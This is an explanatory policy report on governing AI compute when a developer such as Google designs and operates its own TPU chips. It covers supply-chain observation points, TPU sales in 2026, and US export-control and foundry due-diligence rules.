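# Governing AI compute when the developer designs and runs its own chips

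## How AI chips reach their users and where governments can see them

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it needs. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, so a government that knows where those chips are knows a good deal about who could be training what. Lawmakers in this field usually assume that one company designs and sells the chips, another installs them in a data center and rents out time on them, and a developer rents that time to train a model. Google is instead an integrated developer, meaning a company that trains frontier AI models (the most capable of their day) on chips it designs and operates itself.

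### Accelerators, clusters and FLOP

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. Running the finished model for users is called inference. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. They are merchant chips, meaning Nvidia sells them to outside buyers. Google's own line is the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. Its eighth generation came out in April 2026 in two versions, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said the 8t has three times the processing power of Ironwood, the previous generation.

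A single accelerator would take too long to train a frontier model, so operators wire thousands of them into a cluster that works on one job as if it were a single computer. TPUs exchange data over copper links and an optical system in which tiny mirrors steer beams of light toward the right server (Deutscher, 2026, *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations*). Pichai (2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) described a Google network called Virgo that can join a million accelerators at several sites into one supercomputer. An inspector who counted chips one building at a time could badly underestimate the size of a training run on such a network.

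The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers; FLOP/s is the rate per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to train a model. An outsider can estimate it with a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

In a hypothetical example, ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, running at 40 percent of that peak for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A factory or customs record might give the number of chips, and a specification sheet gives the peak rate. The utilization rate and running time are in the operator's logs, and anyone without access to the logs has to guess them.

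### Why governments reach for compute

The usual case for regulating compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report by nineteen specialists. According to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center at Cambridge University, the report argues that large-scale compute is detectable because the data centers are as big as football fields and draw as much electricity as a small town. Compute is also excludable, meaning that a government can keep chips from someone far more easily than it can keep an algorithm from them, and it is quantifiable, in chips or in FLOP. Its supply chain is highly concentrated, with one to three companies at some steps. The report compares this with nuclear material, where each of the sensitive products on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear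 export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Governments can also limit regulation to a small share of chips. High-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 chips of any kind, so rules for them can exempt game consoles and small university clusters.

In 2024 chip design looked almost as concentrated as chip manufacture, but it no longer does. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* lists in-house accelerators at Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, with OpenAI's first due in the second half of 2026. By its count, five of six major AI companies control at least two of the three main inputs (chips, power and models), whereas only Google did in 2021. Google is the furthest along in designing its own chips. Manufacture is still concentrated. The Taiwan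 Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Microsoft's Maia 200 and Meta's chips, as well as the TPU and Nvidia's leading accelerators.

### An Nvidia chip and a TPU, from design to use

Nvidia designs a chip and orders it from TSMC, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC or a specialist firm then packages the chip by bonding the processor to stacks of fast memory, which Nvidia buys from a memory maker such as SK Hynix. A server maker builds the packaged chips into machines. A cloud company buys the machines, installs them in a data center, and rents them by the hour or year to a developer, who uses them to train a model.

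A TPU starts out in much the same way. Google designs the architecture with Broadcom, an American chip company (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Broadcom mostly turns Google's plans into a layout that a factory can make. It has usually also ordered the chips from TSMC and delivered the finished chips to Google. Contract manufacturers put the chips into racks. Google then installs the racks in its own data center, where researchers at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, train models on them.

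| Step | Nvidia chip that a developer rents | TPU that Google uses itself |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Google, with Broadcom |
| Manufacture and packaging | Mainly TSMC, for Nvidia | Mainly TSMC, usually through Broadcom |
| Assembly into machines | Server maker | Contract manufacturer for Google |
| Sale to the data center's operator | Nvidia or server maker to cloud company | None |
| Rental to the developer | Cloud company to developer | None |
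| Training run | Developer | Google DeepMind |

When a developer designs and runs its own chips, the finished machine is no longer sold to a separate data center operator or rented to a separate company that trains the model. Every step before assembly still involves outside companies. Google pays Broadcom for chips, but Broadcom is filling an order for chips Google designed, so a government learns less from the transaction than it would from a sale on the open market. The machines also still have to be shipped, and US law can treat a shipment abroad as an export even when a company sends the goods to itself.

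The contrast is less clear in practice than in the table. Meta has long bought Nvidia chips for its own data centers, so that arrangement also involves no rental, though it does involve a sale. Google is not fully integrated either, since outside companies sell it chips or rent it capacity for some of its computing. Alphabet (2026) told investors in June that Nvidia's GPUs were a core part of its accelerator portfolio. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026) quotes Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, as saying in July that the company would use more third-party capacity while it built up its own.

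### Four points of observation

A government can look for compute at the factory, in transit, at the data center or in the training run itself.

When chips are manufactured, governments can get information about them from TSMC, the packaging firms and the memory makers. These companies know roughly how much they produced and for which customer, and they have no stake in what Google later reports about its models. This applies to TPUs about as well as to Nvidia chips, although converting a factory's figures into a reliable number of TPUs is a separate problem. Nobody at the factory knows what either kind of chip will be used for.

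Shipments of Nvidia's chips usually leave more records outside the company using them than shipments of Google's TPUs do. When Nvidia's chips go to a cloud company, the seller has an invoice and the buyer has a purchase order. If the machines cross a border, there may also be an export license and a customs declaration. An international chip registry, one of the ideas in the 2024 report, would rely on these records, because each sale is an occasion to update the entry. When a TPU is shipped for Google's own use, there is a delivery record between Google and its suppliers and perhaps a customs form. If Google later moves the machine to another of its buildings in the same country, no other company need have any record of the move.

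Data centers are hard to hide. They need building permits and cooling plants, they appear in satellite images, and electric utilities know how much power they deliver to them. Alphabet has more than 30 data centers, so a government would have few sites to inspect. But electricity use shows little more than that the machines are busy. Alphabet's infrastructure also serves Search, YouTube and cloud customers, and nobody can tell from a meter reading whether the machines are training a model or serving many people using a chatbot. The power supply is also no longer entirely external to the company, because Alphabet completed its purchase of Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centers, in March 2026.

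A government can learn the training compute itself only at the training run. The developer's logs show how many chips ran, for how long and how efficiently. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company also has a bill that can be checked against the logs. The bill doesn't show efficiency, but multiplying chip-hours by the chips' peak rate gives a ceiling on the compute. A developer that reported more than that, or implausibly little for the size of the bill, would have to explain the discrepancy. Google has internal accounts that resemble a bill. Ashkenazi said on the April call that Alphabet allocates infrastructure costs between its cloud and consumer businesses according to consumption, so it must measure consumption. An investigator could ask for those accounts, but they would come from Google itself rather than from a separate company.

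### The three routes of a TPU

Until 2026, Google either used its TPUs itself or rented them out through Google Cloud while keeping possession of the machines. Since then, it has also sold TPUs, and some of the buyers rent them to others.

Google serves its own needs first when capacity is scarce. Asked in April how he allocated it, Pichai said he started from what Google DeepMind needed to train frontier models, and he repeated the point in July. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reported that Google was keeping most of its TPUs, either to use or to rent out. This does not show what share Google uses for its own models and services, which is the share that matters most here.

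Rental is the older of the two commercial routes. Thomas Kurian, who heads Google Cloud, said in October that it had more than 100 significant TPU customers, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Pichai had named a few in April, among them the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Google sometimes rents TPUs to competing AI laboratories. There are again two sets of records, because the customer knows what it ran and Google knows what it supplied.

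On 29 April 2026 Pichai told investors that Google would begin to deliver TPUs to "a select group of customers in their own data centers". Ghoshal later wrote that Google had said in April it would *consider* such sales, but the transcript shows that Pichai made a firmer commitment. Ashkenazi was already counting TPU hardware in a cloud order backlog of $462 billion, though most of the backlog was ordinary cloud business. Deliveries began between April and June, and Google Cloud recorded its first revenue from them in the same quarter. Ashkenazi confirmed the deliveries on 22 July without naming a buyer. She expected the vast majority of the revenue from the existing agreements to come in 2027, so the sales are still at an early stage at the end of 2026.

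Google had meanwhile found another kind of buyer. On 18 May it announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, which would put in $5 billion of equity and become the majority owner, according to Bloomberg's *Google, Blackstone to Create AI Cloud Firm With In-House Chips* (2026). The venture aimed to have 500 megawatts of computing capacity by 2027. (Companies describe these deals in megawatts of electricity, which cannot be converted directly into a number of chips or FLOP/s because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.) The press release in StorageNewsletter's *Blackstone Announces Joint Venture with Google to Create New TPU Cloud* (2026) describes a company that rents out TPUs as a service, as an alternative to Google Cloud. Campbell adds in *Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing* that the money was for buying the chips, which makes Google the supplier of the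 venture, now called Crux AI. Because Google also helped to found Crux AI, it is unclear how independent the venture is.

The buyers' names became public in autumn, mostly through sources other than Google. Kurian told an investors' conference in September that Google sold TPU systems directly to customers, and IEEE ComSoc names Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as one of them. As Parekh reads it, the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing instead describes $161.2 billion in five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom. Both accounts may be accurate, for different machines. But if Broadcom is the lessor, a TPU can reach a frontier laboratory without Google selling it to the user or renting it out. On 22 October, Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that TPUs were serving AI in production at Meta, and the headline placed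 them in Meta's own buildings.

Five days later, Oracle (2026) announced that its cloud would offer TPUs. Deutscher calls this Google's first supply of the chips to another hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies), with deployment to start in 2027. News that OpenAI also planned to buy TPUs emerged the same week, but the evidence is thinner. It consists of a report in The Information, relayed by Parekh, that gives no financial terms, and a job advertisement for an engineer to make OpenAI's models run well on TPUs. On 28 October, Kurian told Alphabet investors that TPU systems now went to customers' data centers and to other providers, and named Oracle and Crux AI.

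By early December, Meta was close to leasing about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI for five years, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026), but the parties had not signed. The deal would take three quarters of the capacity that Crux AI plans for 2027. Google would sell the chips, Crux AI would run them, and Meta would use them, which would recreate almost exactly the arrangement that lawmakers originally had in mind.

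### Does integration help or hinder?

There are two opposed hypotheses about what all this means for a government that wants to watch compute.

One view is that integration makes oversight easier. One reason, given in the Leverhulme Centre's summary, is that a few companies are easier to reach agreements with and oversee than many. Another is that the records are in one place. If a developer rents Nvidia chips from four cloud companies, Nvidia has the sales figures, each cloud company has its own bills, and the developer has the logs, so a regulator must request records from all six companies and reconcile them. Google has the chip designs, inventory, cluster layouts and training logs, so a single legally binding demand could in principle obtain them all.

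The rival hypothesis is that integration hinders oversight, because nobody outside the firm can confirm what it reports. Tax authorities receive wage reports from both the employer and the worker, so a false figure survives only if both give it. Similarly, Nvidia's sales should match a cloud provider's purchases, and the provider's bill should match the developer's declared training compute. When Google runs a TPU in its own data center, there is no outside seller or cloud provider to supply a second figure. Even without any intent to deceive, an engineer may leave out a long experiment because it did not seem to be part of the final training run, and no other company's records would reveal the omission.

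The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to. The first mostly concerns how much a government can learn from a firm that reports honestly and carefully, and the second whether it would notice a firm that did not. Much therefore depends on how much of the information a separate seller and landlord would have provided can come from the remaining outsiders (TSMC, Broadcom, the electric utility). It also depends on what the law requires Google to hand over, since even complete records don't help a regulator who has no right to see them.

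Google's change of business in 2026 makes the disagreement over whether integration helps or hinders oversight easier to test, because identical chips now reach users by different routes. If integration hinders oversight, a regulator should be able to confirm more about a TPU at Meta or Oracle than about an identical one in Google's own data center, and each sale should make oversight a little easier. If integration helps, the reverse should be true.

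## US export licensing of TPUs sent to Google's own data centers abroad

A company can export a chip without selling it to anyone. The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on sending commercial technology abroad, define an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner, and a reexport as sending it from one foreign country to another. Neither definition mentions a buyer or a price. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that officials have long read "export" to include physically shipping or transferring hardware abroad. If Google sends a rack of TPUs from a US warehouse to its own data center in Finland, Google is an exporter, even though it still owns the rack.

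The regulations also cover transfers within a foreign country, which occur when an item's end user or end use changes. Selling a rack in Google's Singapore data center to a local bank would count as a transfer, even if the rack stayed where it was. Moving the rack to another Google building in Singapore for the same use would not, so the export rules also miss the internal moves that leave no trace in any other company's records. The rules don't require a license for a TPU shipped from Taiwan to a data center in Iowa either, so regulators learn little from them about the chips Google runs in the United States.

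The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the regulations. Whether a shipment needs a license from BIS depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

### Working out whether a TPU is a controlled chip

Every item on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers and electronic assemblies that contain them fall under 4A090. Google installs TPUs in racks, so a shipment to one of its data centers will usually involve 4A090. The controls also cover related items whose codes end in ".z", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those codes apply to equipment that belongs in another category, such as encryption hardware, but has the same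 computing power.

The present performance limits date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which amended the first chip controls of October 2022. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. A manufacturer's specification sheet normally includes that doubling already, so an outsider can get the formula's result by multiplying the advertised operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers.

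Google gives the Ironwood TPU a peak of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

4,614 × 8 = 36,912

Paragraph "a" of ECCN 3A090 covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Ironwood is at nearly eight times that level.

The formula includes bit length because chips can trade precision for speed. A processor that handles 16-bit numbers typically does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out the difference. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts, so a designer can't escape the control by advertising only the slower, more precise mode.

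Pichai said the newer TPU 8t has three times Ironwood's processing power. If he was comparing single chips at 8 bits, its TPP would be about 110,700. If he was comparing the new chip's 4-bit speed with Ironwood's 8-bit speed, as chip companies sometimes do, it would be about 55,400. Both figures are far above 4,800.

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 can also fall under paragraph "a" if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of 4,400 on 600 square millimeters of silicon has a density of about 7.3, so it is covered. Without this second test, a company could design smaller chips just under the main limit and ship more of them.

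Exporters normally classify their own products. Anyone can check the classification of Ironwood because Google publishes the chip's peak speed, which customers who rent or buy TPUs want to know. A developer that neither sold nor rented out its chips would have no commercial reason to publish that figure, so BIS would have to ask for it.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes most TPUs in Taiwan, and a finished rack might go from an Asian assembly plant to a data center in Singapore without entering the United States. It is still subject to US export controls because of the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made items produced with certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of that technology. Advanced chip factories, including TSMC's, depend on US tools, so the rule can cover a chip made entirely by foreign workers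 in foreign plants.

The rule for advanced chips applied only to certain destinations and recipients until January 2025, when BIS extended it worldwide. BIS kept that scope when it rewrote the surrounding rules in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster points out. BIS can require a license for a chip that is subject to US law, but such a chip doesn't automatically need one. A direct shipment from Taiwan gets no easier treatment than a shipment from California.

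A company that sends a valuable controlled item out of the United States has to file electronic export information, including the item's ECCN, with the US government. A shipment from Taiwan to Finland doesn't pass through a US port, so it doesn't lead to this filing. Taiwanese customs, Finnish customs and the freight company will have records of the shipment, but BIS would have to ask for them.

### Headquarters, country caps and a rule that never took hold

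The 2023 rule required licenses for advanced chips going to countries on three US lists. Country Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers arms-embargoed countries, including China.

A Chinese company could easily avoid a license requirement based only on geography by opening a subsidiary in a country that is on none of the lists. BIS therefore added a headquarters test. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips are going to a data center in Finland. Google passes this test wherever its data centers are, because its parent, Alphabet, is headquartered in California.

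In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions and quotas that depended on the destination. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters would have had to comply with most of the changes from 15 May 2025 and with the rest from 15 January 2026.

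The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Finland, could import chips with few limits, while China and other embargoed countries remained shut out. The countries in between came under national caps. There were more than 120 of them, according to an investor newsletter, Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The basic cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, equivalent to about 21,400 Ironwood chips, or a little more than two of Google's largest Ironwood clusters.

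For companies like Google, a company-wide authorization mattered more than the country caps. A US cloud company that met security conditions could have applied once and then built data centers in most of the world without a license for each shipment and without using up the host country's cap. In return, it would have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in the United States and its close allies combined, with no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.

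To check that Google had no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in a country such as Malaysia, BIS would have needed to know Google's worldwide total, including the TPUs in Iowa that export law doesn't otherwise cover. No export rule now in force requires that total.

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Its May 2025 announcement that it would not do so led to a year and a half of uncertainty. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that on 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the press release announcing the decision was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The finding had little practical effect because the GAO can't make BIS enforce anything.

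In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into the section of the regulations that contained the new worldwide license requirement. After BIS said it wouldn't enforce the new requirement, exporters wondered whether the older headquarters test had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the test still applied to every destination outside the United States. BIS also told "bona fide operators" of data centers that they need not stop using the chips they already had but, as Rosenbaum and Levitt observe, it did not define the term.

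### Three shipments under the rule of November 2026

The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is just the official US term for artificial intelligence, in use since Executive Order 14434.) The rule also limits the computing power that data centers may supply remotely to Chinese companies and changes what chip factories must presume about their customers' designs. The license requirement for each destination matters most for a shipment of TPUs to one of Google's own data centers.

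| Who receives the TPUs | Finland | Singapore | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own data center | No license | No license if the shipper reports | License |
| A buyer with a US parent, such as Meta | No license | No license if the shipper reports | License |
| A buyer with a local parent | No license | License | License |
| A buyer with a Chinese parent | License | License | License |

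The table assumes that no license exception applies and that the data center will not serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

Google needs no license to send TPUs to its own data centers in Finland, because Finland is on none of the three lists, the worldwide requirement is gone, and Alphabet passes the headquarters test. BIS doesn't review the shipment beforehand and gets no special report afterwards. Google must keep its export records for five years and produce them if BIS asks, but BIS has to know about a shipment to ask for its records, and there may be no US filing if the racks came straight from Asia.

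BIS now requires a license to export advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers chips more likely to be diverted to someone else from these countries than from most others. The requirement doesn't apply to chips destined for a company that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". Google can therefore send TPUs to its own data center in Singapore without a license as long as the required reports are filed.

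According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report, and the company that receives the chips doesn't have to. Gayed says this requirement is in section 743.10 of the regulations and that the monthly reporting cycle began on 1 December 2026.

If Google ships the racks itself, it reports on itself. If a contract manufacturer or Broadcom ships them from Asia directly to Google's data center and is legally the reexporter, that outside firm makes the report. Google could presumably arrange its logistics either way. BIS would learn the same facts in both cases, but the outside firm would have less at stake than Google.

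The reports would also be more useful if they gave the chip model, quantity and street address of every delivery, because BIS could then keep a running inventory of TPUs in the five countries and send an inspector to count them. Monthly totals by country would be much harder to check.

Google needs a license to send TPUs to Saudi Arabia, even to its own data center. Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, and Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule restored the earlier license requirements for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The exemption for US companies doesn't apply, because BIS's summary of the rule ties it to "these five countries", as does Morrison Foerster, and Saudi Arabia isn't one of them. Google would have to apply before shipping and tell BIS what it wanted to send, where and for what purpose. BIS could refuse, or could grant the license with conditions on security or use.

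The first two rows of the table are the same. BIS does not distinguish between an integrated developer and a company that buys its chips when deciding who needs a license, provided both are American. A TPU sent to Singapore gets the same treatment whether Google keeps it or sells it to Meta. Crux AI, the new TPU cloud company, should qualify for the same treatment, since its majority owner, Blackstone, is headquartered in New York. If Google rents out a TPU in its own Singapore data center, the shipment falls under the first row, and the remote-access part of the rule governs which customers may use the TPU.

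The exemption also depends on the company, not the building that houses the chips. If Google put TPUs in rented space in Malaysia, with a local landlord in charge of physical security, the chips would still be destined for a US company.

Commerce can add countries to the five, and the summary does not make clear whether US companies would also be exempt in the added countries. The rule may still change, as BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

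### What Congress may change

Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the House in December 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. The bill is best known for a provision that would let Congress review and block licenses for advanced chips going to China and other adversaries, much as Congress reviews large arms sales.

The bill also favors US-owned data centers abroad, by exempting "trusted" US companies from licensing when they send chips to countries other than the adversaries. Google would be an obvious candidate. To be trusted, a company would have to meet security standards, whereas the November rule requires only a US headquarters and a set of reports. The bill would therefore require more of Google in Singapore than BIS does now, but it might require less in Saudi Arabia, where an exemption could replace the license.

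Congress has tried before to attach chip controls to the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. In 2025 it considered adding the GAIN AI Act, which would have given US buyers priority over Chinese buyers, but left it out of the final text. According to The Washington Sun, Congress was again considering stricter chip controls in the defense bill on 3 December 2026, and lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval.

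### Should a US company's own sites be exempt?

BIS's stated reason for singling out the five countries is diversion, and the exemption makes a good deal of sense on that ground. Diversion usually needs a middleman, such as a reseller or a little-known data center company, to buy chips that end up with someone who could not have bought them openly. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected export violations, though BIS doesn't name Megaspeed as the reason for the rule. A company of that kind now needs a license for new chips. Google, by contrast, is short of TPUs and wants them for its own models and customers, and its executives and most valuable assets are within reach of US courts.

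TPUs have also had some inherent protection against smuggling. A smuggler can sell an Nvidia server to any of thousands of engineers who know how to run it, but a TPU rack taken from a Google data center would be much less useful without Google's network, software and spare parts. That protection will weaken as Google delivers complete systems to other companies and more people outside Google learn to operate them.

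There is also a commercial argument for the exemption. BIS says it wants the world to adopt American technology. Gayed, who recommends Nvidia shares in the same article, welcomes the exemption because it gives US companies an advantage over foreign competitors in five fast-growing markets. He also argues, without giving figures, that the old caps pushed allied governments toward suppliers outside the United States. Still, a US cloud company waiting for a license while demand grows could well lose customers to a competitor that already has chips installed.

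The main objection to the exemption is that BIS learns about a shipment only after it has happened. A license applicant has to explain the shipment beforehand, while BIS can still ask questions or refuse. With monthly reports, a rack could run in Singapore for weeks before BIS knew it was there. Filing a false report is an offense under US export law, but that deters a company only if BIS can detect false reports.

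The license requirement is the same for everyone, but integration changes how BIS can verify reports. BIS can check a monthly report on Nvidia servers against sales records. Google's shipments of TPUs to itself involve no sale, so BIS would have to check with the companies that made and delivered the hardware, or with the host country's customs service.

Customs services may not be much help in checking reports on TPUs. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules. The minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said they lacked proper records of chip customers, and Malaysia had asked Washington for the names. He was talking about Nvidia's chips, which at least have a seller who knows the buyers, and Malaysia would be no better placed to check a report on TPUs.

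Outsiders also cannot easily judge how much risk the exemption leaves uncovered. Bureaucracy Times objects that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion and did not show that new licenses would work better than stricter enforcement of the old rules. Exempting Google leaves little risk uncovered if nearly all the suspected cases involve local resellers, but more if some involve chips that US companies own and others use. In that case, much depends on how well the remote-access controls work.

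The exemption looks reasonable as a safeguard against smuggling when Google owns the building, and somewhat less so when it rents space. But the rule gives BIS oddly uneven information about Google's computing power. BIS will receive regular reports about TPUs in Singapore, where Google can ship them without applying for a license, and an application for each license Google needs for Saudi Arabia. It will receive neither for TPUs in Finland or the United States.

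BIS could make the reports more reliable without bringing back licenses by asking Broadcom and the contract manufacturers where they delivered Google's racks, then comparing the addresses with the monthly reports. This would work best for racks that go straight from the factory to one of the five countries. If the racks went first to a Google warehouse in the United States, the manufacturers would know only that address, and only Google would know where the racks went next.

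## What chip factories and packagers must establish about in-house designs

US export rules also put duties on the companies that make the chips. Since January 2025 TSMC has had to work out whether an advanced chip it makes for a customer is a controlled AI chip, and in some cases to tell BIS how many it sold. These duties come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.)

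### A presumption the foundry has to overcome

BIS wrote the rule because foundries largely relied on what a chip's designer told them about its performance, and the designer could lie. Their contracts could bar them from analyzing the design file, and BIS concedes that the file is hard to interpret anyway. An older warning sign for foundries was a package with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. But some chips with fewer transistors also reach the control limits. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company build it into a more powerful package.

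The 2025 rule relies on things a factory can measure. It covers logic chips, which compute rather than store data, if the foundry makes them on a 16/14-nanometer process or a newer one, or with non-planar transistors. Before a foundry or packaging company exports such a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, it must presume that the chip falls under paragraph "a" of ECCN 3A090 and is meant for data centers. That takes in a great many ordinary chips for phones, televisions and cars, so BIS allowed three ways to overcome the presumption:

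- A designer that BIS has approved or authorized supplies a datasheet, or another attestation, showing that the chip is below the performance limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list attests to the same thing.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the ceiling rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The published text gives no figure for 2028.) The count is an approximation:

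approximated transistor count = transistors per square millimeter × area of the die

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package can hold several. Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter. A 250-square-millimeter die then counts as 25 billion transistors and passes on its own, but two of them in one package count as 50 billion and fail. Adding up the transistors across a package stops a designer from getting under the limit by splitting a large chip into smaller ones.

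The presumption mostly affects loose chips being shipped to a designer or packager. It doesn't apply to anything classified under 4A090, such as a finished TPU rack.

### What approved status spares Google

BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, MediaTek (a Taiwanese chip company) and Meta. A committee of government agencies had reviewed factors such as each company's export compliance and ability to prevent diversion.

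An authorized designer has had less scrutiny. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5 (mainly US partners in export control), and it must have no parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also let the foundry report on it to BIS every quarter. The foundry submits a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the designer lacks a website or is paying too much, and lists the name, model number (if known) and quantity of each controlled chip it sold to the designer.

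Approved status does not remove the presumption for the TPU itself. A datasheet can clear a phone processor that is below the limits, but Ironwood is far above them, so an accurate datasheet would confirm that it is a controlled chip. However, Alphabet's status makes TPUs eligible for a license exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets private companies outside the D:5 countries and Macau receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them, provided they have no D:5 or Macau parent. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this exception in November 2026. A plant in Thailand that packages TPUs could presumably use it to receive the dies without a license.

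More importantly for Google, foundries don't have to include approved designers in the quarterly reports. BIS therefore gets regular unit counts for a little-known German designer's AI chips but not for TPUs. In its commentary on the rule, BIS says foundries must still vet approved designers and report the results, but the regulation itself exempts sales to them from the quarterly report. BIS can impose reporting on an approved designer that raises security concerns.

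Companies that apply for approval must describe the advanced chips they expect to design, including their performance and known end uses, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. But the agencies themselves chose the first 33 companies, and BIS doesn't say whether these supplied the same information.

Google has little reason to misdescribe a TPU to TSMC, but the exemption is a poor fit for a government that wants to know how much computing power Google has.

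Even the existing reports may soon dwindle. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (April 2026) moved a deadline in the rule from 13 April to 31 December. After that date, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days. If BIS approves the application, the foundry can stop reporting; otherwise the designer soon loses its authorized status. From July 2027 the reports would cover at most a few recent applicants, unless BIS postpones the deadline again.

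Google also appears on a separate list, for receiving chips rather than designing them. The regulations, as posted on CustomsMobile, include an entry dated 14 July 2026 that lets Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta receive advanced chips without a license, on terms set by the destination rules. If that entry remained after the November rewrite, Google may not need a license for its own data center in Saudi Arabia.

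### Who lost their way out in November 2026

The November rule did not change the rules for approved and authorized designers, but it reduced the options for some others. According to the South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026), a transistor count from a foundry or an approved packager no longer clears a chip if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer can now overcome the presumption only through approved or authorized status.

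| Designer | Ways to clear a chip before November 2026 | Ways to clear a chip now | Quarterly unit reports on its controlled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon or Meta (approved) | Datasheet or transistor count | Unchanged | No |
| German company (authorized) | Datasheet or transistor count | Unchanged | Yes |
| Singapore company without either status | Transistor count | None until it gains approval | No |
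| Company with a Chinese parent | Transistor count | None | No |

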